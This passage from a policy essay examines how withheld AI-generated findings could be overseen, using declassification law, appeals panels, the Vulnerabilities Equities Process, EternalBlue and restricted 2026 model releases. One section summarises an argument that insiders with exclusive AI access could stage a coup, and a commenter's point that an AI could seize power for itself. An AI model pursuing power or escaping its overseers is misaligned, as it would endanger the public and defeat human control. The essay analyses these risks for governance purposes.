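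Sagar is right that oversight can't remove the need for trust, but it can reduce it. Overseers with opposing interests are less likely to cover for one another, and some can threaten to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes how the House intelligence committee can seek to disclose classified information. The President has five days to object in writing, and the committee can then refer the matter to the whole House. An expiry date also limits how long the public has to trust the overseers, because once the finding is released, anyone can judge whether they did their job.

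### Default dates in American classification

The main American rules on classified information come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. The Federation of American Scientists singled out for praise its principle that no information may remain classified indefinitely. The order sets a series of dates:

| Time limit | When it applies | How an agency can extend it |
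|---|---|---|
| A specific date or event, or 10 years | When an official first classifies the information | The official can set up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough |
| 25 years | Records of permanent historical value | Nine exemptions, covering matters such as codes, current war plans and serious harm to foreign relations |
| 50 years | Most records exempted at 25 years | Longer protection for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and for other information in extraordinary cases |
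| 75 years | Records exempted at 50 years | An appeals panel must approve any further exemption |

The order doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act, so Restricted Data still has no expiry date. It also doesn't cover most findings by a private company's AI system, because the government doesn't own or control them.

Records are declassified automatically at 25 years, on 31 December, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies try to review records first so that they can claim exemptions, and these reviews take a great deal of labour. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, and that in October 2026 it ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify and declassify documents.

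Public interest doesn't guarantee a quick review either. In September 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise the President, was still pressing for a review of two sets of records that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 had compiled. One summarises the President's daily intelligence briefings, and the other records what senior officials told the commission. According to the Board's *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), the commission had wanted its records released to the fullest extent possible.

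Anyone who doesn't want to wait 25 years can request a mandatory declassification review, which requires the agency to reconsider a particular document. The requester has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, and the agency can decline if it has reviewed the information in the past two years. This works for a historian who knows that a meeting took place and wants the minutes, but it would not work for a patient who doesn't know that an AI system has named a treatment for her disease.

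### The appeals panel

If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995. The departments of State, Defense and Justice each have a member, as do the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the President's national security adviser. The CIA can add a temporary voting member for cases about its own information. The National Security Council's member chaired the panel in December 2023 (Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, 2023).

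The panel decides by majority vote, and only the President can overturn its decisions. Intelligence officials could veto them from 2003 until Obama's order abolished the veto.

The panel is made up of government officials, but it has usually overruled agencies at least in part. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that from 1996 to the 2015 fiscal year the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, or about three-quarters. It declassified 694 completely. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) has the most recent figures. In fiscal year 2024 the panel reviewed 33 documents, released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. It changed the agency's decision for 79 percent of the documents, though the 20 it released in full contained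 only 140 of the 436 pages.

Aftergood (2009) points out in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy* that each reversal usually means officials overruled a colleague's agency. This is some evidence against Sagar's pessimism. Officials sworn to secrecy can still check other officials if they have no stake in the particular secret. But the reversal rate does not measure how often agencies wrongly classify documents, because people appeal the cases they think they can win. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), a small group of researchers dominates the process.

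The panel's main weakness is delay. In the 2024 fiscal year it decided 14 appeals and closed 44 others because they did not qualify or the requester withdrew. It received 34 new appeals, so the backlog shrank by 24, to about 1,200. At that rate, clearing it would take about 50 years. One of the appeals decided that year had a 2014 case number and concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961.

More than 1,200 appeals were still waiting for a decision from the declassification appeals panel in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. An agency has a year to answer a request and 180 days to answer an internal appeal, and the requester can go to the panel if the agency misses these deadlines.

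That month, new rules in *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) let the panel send such cases back to the agency, which then gets another year or 180 days. An agency that ignored a request for a year can therefore ignore it for a second year. LLRX had recommended penalties for agencies that are slow to hand over records, but the notice contains none.

The notice did adopt another of LLRX's recommendations. The panel's decisions now set precedents, and agencies must change their classification guides to match them. One ruling might therefore settle many similar appeals. But a document still stays secret while the agency says nothing, so an agency that wants secrecy has little reason to hurry.

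### The British 20-year rule

Britain used to release most government records after 30 years. A 2010 law shortened this to 20, and the government phased in the change over about a decade. A department that wants to keep a record longer has to apply to a minister, who takes advice from the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives. The council, whose members include historians, archivists and former officials, can question the department's reasons and ask it to reconsider.

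The American panel can order an agency to release a document, but all its members are government officials. The British council has independent members, but the minister can reject their advice. For an AI company's withheld findings, it would be better to give independent members the power to order release.

Neither country's timetable suits such findings. Historians can still learn a good deal from a diplomatic cable released after 20 years, but a treatment withheld that long is much less useful to the patients who needed it at the start.

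### Making the censor go to court

American courts have dealt with the problem of delay most directly in cases about censorship. Maryland once required cinemas to get a licence from a board of censors before showing a film. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the licensing system lacked three safeguards:

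- The censor must prove that the law allows it to ban the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or ask a court to ban it.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court reasoned that because their job is to censor, censors are likely to be less sympathetic to free expression than judges. If exhibitors had to bring and pay for a long lawsuit themselves, many would not bother. The judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 applied these standards to the licensing of encryption programs.

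A similar rule now applies to national security letters, in which the FBI demands customer records from a company and can forbid it to reveal the demand. In 2008 a federal appeals court suggested that the FBI could make these gag orders constitutional by telling companies they may object and, if one does, asking a judge within 30 days to approve the order. Congress wrote a version of this into law in 2015, so a company can contest a gag order without starting a lawsuit.

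The *Freedman* rules protect speakers from the government, so they don't oblige a company to publish its own model's answers. A legislature could still adapt the idea and require a company to justify each restriction to an outside panel within a fixed time. But a panel judging a list of viral mutations would need expert help, and if that help came only from the company, the company could easily meet its burden of proof.

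### An advocate for people who don't know

In 1997 the British Parliament created special advocates for deportation cases that involve national security. A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret evidence that one party can't see and argues on that party's behalf. After reading it, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with that party without permission.

A false allegation is hard to challenge when the person who could explain what happened doesn't know what it is. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, had to be told enough of the case against them to instruct their advocates effectively. Since 2015, the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on a standing group of outsiders with security clearances,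 mainly when a case raises a new or significant legal question.

An advocate for the release of a scientific finding would have no client. She could partly make up for this by consulting people before reading the finding. In the physician's case, she could ask lung specialists how many patients die and which treatments they already have. After reading the answer, she could argue that the company should release the compound without the mutations, or that an attacker would learn little from the mutations. She would need her own virologist and a salary that the company did not control.

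Sagar's objection applies to her too, since the public can't watch her work. But her job is to argue against the company, which gives her a reason to look for weaknesses that a neutral reviewer might miss. Her written arguments could also become public when the restriction ends, so she would expect others to judge them eventually.

### A 90-day limit

An expiry date is useful only if it comes before other people make the same discovery. German physicists thought of plutonium about two months after Turner did, and two AI companies announced on the same day that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance in every 90-day period that someone else will publish a withheld finding. The chance that it is still secret after four periods, or about a year, is

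$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

and after two years it is about 6 percent. A 25-year limit would almost never make any difference.

Suppose instead that the limit is 90 days, and that on 1 March 2027 the company with the antiviral compound decides to withhold the system's whole answer. It deposits a sealed copy with an independent registry, which publishes this log entry:

| Item | Public entry |
|---|---|
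| Number and date | 27-014, 1 March 2027 |
| Field | Biology |
| Reason for withholding | Danger |
| Decided by | Five named members, 4 votes to 1 |
| Lapses on | 30 May 2027, unless the panel renews it |
| Fingerprint of the sealed file | A string of 64 characters |

The registry calculates the fingerprint from the file with a standard mathematical function. Changing even one character of the file would change the fingerprint, so anyone can later check that the company releases the same file it sealed in March. If the file were very short, an outsider could work out its contents by calculating the fingerprints of likely answers until one matched. To prevent this, the registry adds a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint.

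If the company wants to keep the answer secret after 30 May, it has to apply by 16 May. It must show that publication would still add to the danger, explain what it has done to reduce the danger since March, and estimate when another laboratory will find the compound. The advocate replies, and the restriction continues only if a majority of an outside panel, whose members the company did not choose, votes to renew it.

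If the company does nothing, the restriction lapses, whereas a document stays classified when an agency ignores a declassification request. Automatic expiry gives the company a good reason to meet its deadlines, but it could be disastrous if the answer were dangerous and someone forgot to file the application. The panel should therefore be able to grant one 14-day extension on its own initiative, but no more without a vote on the merits.

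Suppose the panel renews the restriction in May because a vaccine is in trials. On 10 July, a university group in Seoul publishes the same compound and the same mutations. Anyone can send the paper to the registry. If it matches the sealed file, the company has five days to release the parts of its answer that appear in the paper. Anything else in the file, such as a better way to make the compound, goes back to the panel.

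The registry should make this comparison only for published work. If it also compared private submissions, an attacker could submit one list of mutations after another and learn from the replies which was right. A laboratory that has found the compound but not published it could still tell the panel in confidence, and the panel could consider this at the next renewal.

The length of the limit matters because the reason for secrecy may disappear soon after a review. If it is equally likely to disappear at any time between reviews, secrecy will last half an interval too long on average. With a 90-day limit, that is 45 days, during which a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year would have saved about 1,200. With yearly renewal, as for patent secrecy orders, the average delay would be six months, during which the treatment would have saved 5,000.

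### Navaie's procedure

Few people have proposed detailed rules for such decisions about AI research. Navaie sets out a procedure for withholding material from AI safety studies, such as model weights or instructions for attacking a model. A committee considers each restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert on the subject. The committee has to put five things in writing:

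1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how likely this is and how much harm it would do
3. whether deleting parts or limiting access would reduce the risk
4. how widely the material can be shared
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the level of secrecy, the kind of material, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone can challenge the restriction on the grounds that it is too broad, that the committee is not independent enough, or that the secrecy has continued past its review date. A challenge leads to a second review by a new committee, in which at least half the members took no part in the first decision.

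This would be a large improvement on what AI companies do now. Breit's committee had no appeals process, and the archive for AI-designed toxins has no review date. Naming the members also makes it possible to hold each of them responsible, which Bovens considers the fairest approach.

The date on the form only sets when the committee should consider wider release. If the committee never meets, or meets and does nothing, the material stays secret unless someone challenges the delay. The challenger has to argue from the log, which doesn't include the committee's assessment of the danger, and nobody who has read the withheld material argues for release. Up to half of the second committee may also be defending their own earlier decision. Navaie describes the procedure as a minimum, so a journal or a government could make the secrecy lapse automatically and add an advocate cleared to read the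 material, without changing the rest.

The procedure also gives the lead researcher a seat. This makes sense when the danger is that others will force her to publish, but a researcher employed by a company may share its interest in secrecy. For company research, Navaie lets the internal safety team replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, although important safety claims still need a named external reviewer.

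### Routine renewals

Short limits can overload the panel that decides renewals. Suppose a company withholds 40 findings a year and keeps each one secret for two years on average. About 80 restrictions would be in force at any time, and with a 90-day limit the panel would have to decide about 320 renewals a year. The American appeals panel decided 14 appeals in the 2024 fiscal year. A panel with 320 cases would be tempted to approve them all after a quick look. Patent secrecy orders come up for renewal every year and agencies lift very few of them, which suggests that this can happen.

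If the panel does examine every case properly, a different problem arises, because every renewal is another chance to release something dangerous by mistake. Take the five independent judges from the voting example, whose majority is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. If a finding stays dangerous for two years and the panel reviews it eight times, the chance of at least one wrongful release is

$$1-(1-0.0086)^8 \approx 0.067$$

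or almost 7 percent. This assumes that the errors at each review are independent. The true figure would be lower if the same judges saw the same evidence every time, but then the repeated reviews would achieve less as well.

The panel could reduce both problems by basing the limit on how soon it expects someone else to make the discovery. It could set the next review at a quarter of that time, which is about 90 days if it expects rediscovery in one year, or six months if it expects it in two. For the second finding, this would halve the work and reduce the chance of a wrongful release over two years to about 3.4 percent, but the finding would stay secret for an average of three months after the reason for secrecy had ended, instead of 45 days. The company would have an incentive to exaggerate the time to rediscovery, which is another reason to check its past estimates.

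### What a log gives away

The public log could itself be dangerous. Flerov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb from the absence of papers on fission, and a log entry is a much clearer sign than missing papers. If the March entry had said "treatment for viral lung infection, escape mutations withheld", a rival or an attacker could have put the same question to another AI system thousands of times, because a long search is much more attractive when the searcher knows that an answer exists.

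American agencies have a standard way of avoiding this. They can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if admitting it would do harm, as ODNI's *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) explains. Applying this to a log would bring back the original problem, because nobody could appeal a decision the company refused to acknowledge.

A better solution is to keep two logs. The advocate and the panel would see a full entry for every finding on the day the company withheld it. The public would see only the field, the reason and the expiry date. The registry could publish these public entries in batches every three months so that nobody could link one to a recent event. If a company worked only on viruses, even listing the field as "biology" might reveal too much, so the registry could combine its entries with those of other companies.

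Outsiders could then object to the number of restrictions or how long they last, but rarely to a particular one. This would be a serious problem if release depended on their objections, but it matters less if every restriction expires unless the company can justify it to people who have read the finding.

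## Power from access to what others may not see

People who withhold a finding have it from the first day, even if an expiry date limits how long the public goes without it. A company that seals its antiviral compound in a registry for 90 days can use the compound during that time.

### What the holder can do with a secret

A quick way to profit from a secret is to trade on it. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the investment firm Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer. Muddy Waters bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, published a report on the flaws and gave MedSec part of the profit. American insider-trading law mainly punishes people who trade in breach of a duty, such as an engineer who secretly trades on her employer's discovery. The employer is usually free to trade on its own research. So if a company's model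 learned to forge Bitcoin signatures, the company could probably bet against Bitcoin before telling anyone.

A government can use a secret against its enemies as long as they don't notice. In the Second World War, British codebreakers read German naval messages, and commanders sometimes sent aircraft to fly over ships whose position they already knew, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found them. A finding used this way loses its value once it is published, so its users will oppose release even if publication would endanger nobody else.

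The holder can also build on a finding while others are still looking for it. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Because its AI system is better, it needs 12 months for each further discovery, while the rival needs 18. If the company publishes nothing, its lead grows by six months with each discovery and reaches 30 months after four. If it has to publish each finding six months after making it, the rival can always start from the latest one, and the lead stays at six months. A series of secrets can therefore give a company much more power than any one of them would.

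Whoever holds restricted knowledge or models also chooses who else gets access, and people who hope to be chosen have a reason to be agreeable to the holder. According to a second-hand account from late 2026, a small group of American physicists was seeking preferred access to models and computing power from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had formed a committee to consider which foreign colleagues to let in. According to the same account, a workshop limited some sessions to academics because participants feared that people connected to the companies would use better models to exploit their ideas. Neither claim has been independently confirmed.

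Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an oracle that works exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. The operator might have no right to that power and might not use it for the common good. Limiting who may question the oracle keeps its answers from terrorists, but it also gives more power to the few people who still have access.

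People who hold a secret may not exploit it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the encryption method now known as RSA, which American researchers published in 1977. GCHQ made little use of his discovery and kept it secret until 1997, by which time the Americans' version was protecting commerce on the internet.

### Exclusive access and coups

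In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. One of the dangers they describe is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse.
2. AI systems could do much of what those people do, so plotters would need fewer of them.
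3. The systems would be good at the things that matter in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning.
4. One AI project could get far ahead of the others, because AI that can do AI research would help the leader improve fastest.
5. Within that project, a few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves, citing security or productivity.

If all five are true, a handful of people could have the means to carry out a coup, and nobody outside would know how powerful those means were.

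The Soviet coup of August 1991 supports the first premise, since it collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The second is harder to accept for the near future, because robots and weapons have to be made in factories, and the workers there would notice. Davidson and his colleagues reply that plotters could instead hack the state's existing military systems, and that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. But plotters can't hack people, and most armies still depend mainly on them.

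The best evidence for the third premise concerns hacking. According to Mint, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on OpenAI's own risk scale. But skill at hacking is still far less than the ability to govern a country whose people don't want to obey.

The fourth premise combines a company's lead over its rivals with its lead over everyone else. The leading companies seem close to one another, since OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Their lead over everyone else may be much larger. Business Today, relaying an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, describes unreleased models at both companies as far more capable than the public ones. Plotters would need to be ahead of whoever defends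 the state. If the government had only the public models, any of the leading companies might be ahead of it, even if none was far ahead of the others.

The Axios report also counts against the fifth premise, because so many insiders were willing to talk. But a security rule limiting the best model to ten people would look responsible and would remove most of the potential witnesses.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems, since they could hardly use people to control the systems during the attempt. A system with aims of its own could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it is also a danger to the country.

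The full argument is speculative, and it concerns control of whole AI systems more than single findings. But its fifth premise realistically describes how exclusive access could arise, because nobody has to plan it. A body that, for good reasons, restricts a dangerous capability to as few people as possible has given those people exclusive access to it.

### How American agencies decide which software flaws to keep

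Government hackers have faced this conflict of interest for years. A zero-day is a software flaw its maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An American agency that finds one can tell the maker, which protects the software's users, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. In 2010 the government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make this choice. The "equities" are different agencies' interests in a flaw.

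Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how the process works. Its review board includes the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The agency that found the flaw recommends keeping it secret or disclosing it, and can call experts to support its view. If the agencies can't agree, they vote.

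| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The secretariat tells the other agencies about the flaw | 1 business day |
| Each agency explains how disclosure or secrecy would affect its work | 5 days |
| After a decision to disclose, the finder tells the maker | 7 business days |
| After a decision to withhold, the board reconsiders | Every year |
| If criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, the board decides again | 1 business day |

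In 2017 the White House issued a new charter that put the National Security Council in charge. The charter favours disclosing a software flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board considers how many people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage this would cause and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for operations and also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for this risk. Even a software maker often can't tell how many hospitals or power stations use its code.

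On paper, this process is better than most arrangements for withholding scientific findings. It has a written standard, short deadlines and a yearly review, none of which Breit's committee had. But several members want the flaws for their own operations, and no member represents the public. The charter also puts the NSA, one of the main users of the flaws, in charge of running the process as its secretariat. Some flaws never reach the board, including those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms. Only the duty to report to the congressional intelligence committees is set by law. The rest is policy, which a president can change.

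The published figures don't show whether the board tends to disclose flaws or withhold them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new and 10 had come up in earlier years, but it doesn't give the number withheld. Congress also asked how many of the disclosed flaws the makers had repaired, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

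Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, when they disclosed 29, the board withheld at most three. At that rate, it would take more than three years to withhold as many flaws as the 10 older ones that the board released in 2023 alone. Perhaps 2023 was an unusual year, or the board withheld more in the past than officials suggested. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, pointed out that the public also doesn't know how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want it repaired.

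### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that the government kept secret was in Microsoft Windows. The NSA built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it and used the tool for more than five years. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, quotes a former employee who called the resulting intelligence "unreal". In the early years, when the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but they did so only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

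Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then put the tool online, and on 12 May criminals used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, tax offices in Brazil and the Interior Ministry in Russia. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military and called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them.

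Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". He was right that an intelligence agency needs some way into its targets' computers, but the case against the decision on EternalBlue is about who made it. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Bruce Schneier infers from the reported dates that the NSA found the flaw after the 2010 process began. But the agencies didn't follow that process until 2014. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that before then only the NSA was reviewing flaws, internally. So in the first years the NSA, which used EternalBlue, was probably also the only agency deciding whether to keep it secret.

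The NSA collected the intelligence, while most of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. Even an honest agency can decide wrongly in that position. If it counts its own gain in full and only a quarter of the harm to others, it will keep a flaw secret until the expected harm is four times the gain.

Better AI makes keeping flaws harder to defend. A 2017 study by the RAND Corporation of one private collection estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year. If that rate is constant, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is

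$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^5 \approx 0.25$$

If AI systems raised the yearly rate to 30 percent, the chance would be 83 percent. The agency's exclusive knowledge of the flaw would last a much shorter time, and the public would be much more likely to face an attacker who had also found it.

### Restricted models in 2026

AI companies now decide who may use systems that find such flaws in large numbers. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to about 40 members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google said on 30 September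 it would, for now, release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to selected users.

Employees may be able to use a model earlier than the public and with fewer limits. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run their models internally without the safeguards that apply to public versions. Gioino (2026) notes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged doing this in tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. An employee could therefore get an answer to a question that the model would refuse to answer for a customer.

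An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the federal government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA administers the classified tests.

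The NSA would therefore have an early look at systems that are extremely good at finding the flaws it uses. The government completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders couldn't yet tell whether the framework stopped the NSA from searching for flaws during a test and keeping them secret. The equities process might not cover such flaws if a company shared its model's discoveries under an agreement that forbade disclosure.

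A bill introduced on 10 November would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their models for 30 days, extendable by another 30, and could generally release them only after following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from endless delay, but the bill would turn the NSA's advice into something close to a veto. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

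### The case for early access

Defenders of restricted release argue that equal access would help attackers most, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to repair all of them. If everyone got a flaw-finding model on the same day, criminals could exploit the flaws it found before anyone had repaired them. Giving software makers the model first lets defenders act first, as the advance notice to cryptographers did before Anthropic published its lattice papers.

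The early results support them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites Anthropic's report in May that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, including hundreds of serious ones in their own software. Anthropic didn't release the underlying data, so outsiders can't confirm the figures. But even if the true number were much smaller, a public release in April would have exposed many systems.

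A head start is useful only if defenders fix the flaws before it ends. Aspen Digital reports that finding flaws is no longer the main constraint, because checking them, writing patches and getting users to install them now take longer. The WannaCry ransomware spread two months after Microsoft had released a patch, because many people hadn't installed it. An AI company that restricts its model for safety should therefore publish how many of the reported flaws remain unfixed. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether more time would help defenders or whether the restriction now mainly benefits the partners who have access.

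The argument also justifies less access than the partners may get. A bank that needs to repair its own software has a good claim to know about flaws in it, but no similar claim to use a model that can examine a competitor's products. Small firms, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, need repairs as badly as large companies do, so the AI company should choose partners by what software they maintain, not by how well it knows them. The argument doesn't apply to early access in physics, because no attacker is waiting to exploit a proof.

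### Banning use while the finding is secret

One remedy is to forbid the holder of a secret finding to use it. A company that withheld the antiviral compound as too dangerous could not sell it, patent it or trade on it until release. Companies would then have much less reason to call a commercial secret dangerous. The rule would need an exception for uses that protect people, since a software maker has to use its knowledge of a flaw to repair it.

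This remedy fails where using the secret knowledge leaves no trace that outsiders can recognise. The Germans didn't know that the British were using their messages, because each success seemed to have another cause. A chemist who has read the oracle's answer can't forget it. She may abandon three unpromising projects and start a fourth, and neither she nor an inspector could prove that the answer influenced her. A ban works better for trades, patents and products, because they leave dated records. Once the finding is public, a regulator can compare those records with the date the company sealed its file.

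That check would need a change in the law, at least for trading, because a company may usually trade on its own research. A legislature could make it an offence to trade on a finding while withholding it on grounds of danger. A company could keep its commercial freedom by calling the finding a trade secret, but it would then have to give up the claim that it was protecting the public.

### Logging who asks and who reads

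A company could record every question that staff ask an unreleased model and everyone who opens a withheld answer. The log would help investigators find out who knew what before a suspicious trade, and staff who knew about the log might be less tempted to trade on what they had seen.

A log that only the company reads does little to restrain the company. The supervisors who approved EternalBlue's targets presumably kept records, but those records protected the NSA's operations rather than the owners of vulnerable computers. An outside auditor would need to be able to read the log, and the staff who used the model should not be able to alter it. Even then, the log would not capture what people told each other in conversation.

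CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House described controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, but it mentioned no check on what executives or officials may ask a model to do. The auditors could therefore find that every model fully obeys its instructions and still miss the danger that worries Davidson and his colleagues.

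### Rival custodians

Davidson and his colleagues recommend giving several independent parties access to advanced AI, so that nobody has exclusive access. Each party could then notice if another misused it, and could use the same capabilities to defend itself. With a single dangerous finding, however, each additional party that knows it could leak it, and parties that all benefit from the secret may prefer to keep it among themselves.

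A method that Adi Shamir, the third inventor of RSA, published in 1979 lets several custodians guard a file that none of them can read alone. The owner encrypts the file with a secret key $k$, which is a number, and chooses two more numbers, $a$ and $b$, at random. These define a curve:

$$f(x) = k + ax + bx^2$$

Each of five custodians receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at $x = 0$ is the key, so any three custodians can open the file together. Two points fit a curve for every possible key, so two custodians learn nothing about the key. This is exactly true when the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, as it does in practice. Three rivals would have to agree before anyone could read the file, and it could still be opened if two custodians lost their points.

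Dividing the key works well for an archive such as the one IBBIS keeps, where the dangerous material is too long to remember and future users don't already have it. It does much less to restrain whoever made the discovery, because the AI company has read the answer before it divides the key and can keep a copy.

### Separating the judge from the user

Whoever decides whether to withhold a finding should not be able to gain from using it. In the equities process, the agencies that hack would give evidence about what a flaw is worth to them but would not vote, and someone other than the NSA would run the secretariat. In an AI company, the release board could exclude anyone from the divisions that sell products or trade, and anyone whose pay depends on the share price.

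Secrecy weakens this remedy less than the others, because outsiders can see who sits on a board and who employs its members without learning about its cases. But secrecy still affects the evidence, since the judges would learn a flaw's value from the hackers who want to keep it secret, and hardly anyone could contradict them. An advocate with clearance could ask how many targets the flaw had helped to reach and whether the agency had another way in.

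Under the same separation, an agency that does no hacking would test new models instead of the NSA. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the November bill, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This argument supports keeping the reviews in government but not in the NSA, because Congress can fund another agency's capacity and the government can give its staff clearances. NSA specialists could advise the new agency on what to test for, while the agency's own staff ran the models and reported any flaws they found to the software makers.
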